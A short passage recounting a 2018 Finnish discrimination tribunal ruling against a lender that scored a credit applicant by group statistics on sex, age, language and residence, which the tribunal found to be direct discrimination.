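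Finland's discrimination tribunal decided such a case in 2018. A man had applied for credit to buy building materials online. The lender did not examine his income or finances. It scored him by the payment records of people who shared his sex, age, first language and place of residence, in effect substituting group averages for the missing data about him. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a fine of €100,000 if the lender continued.
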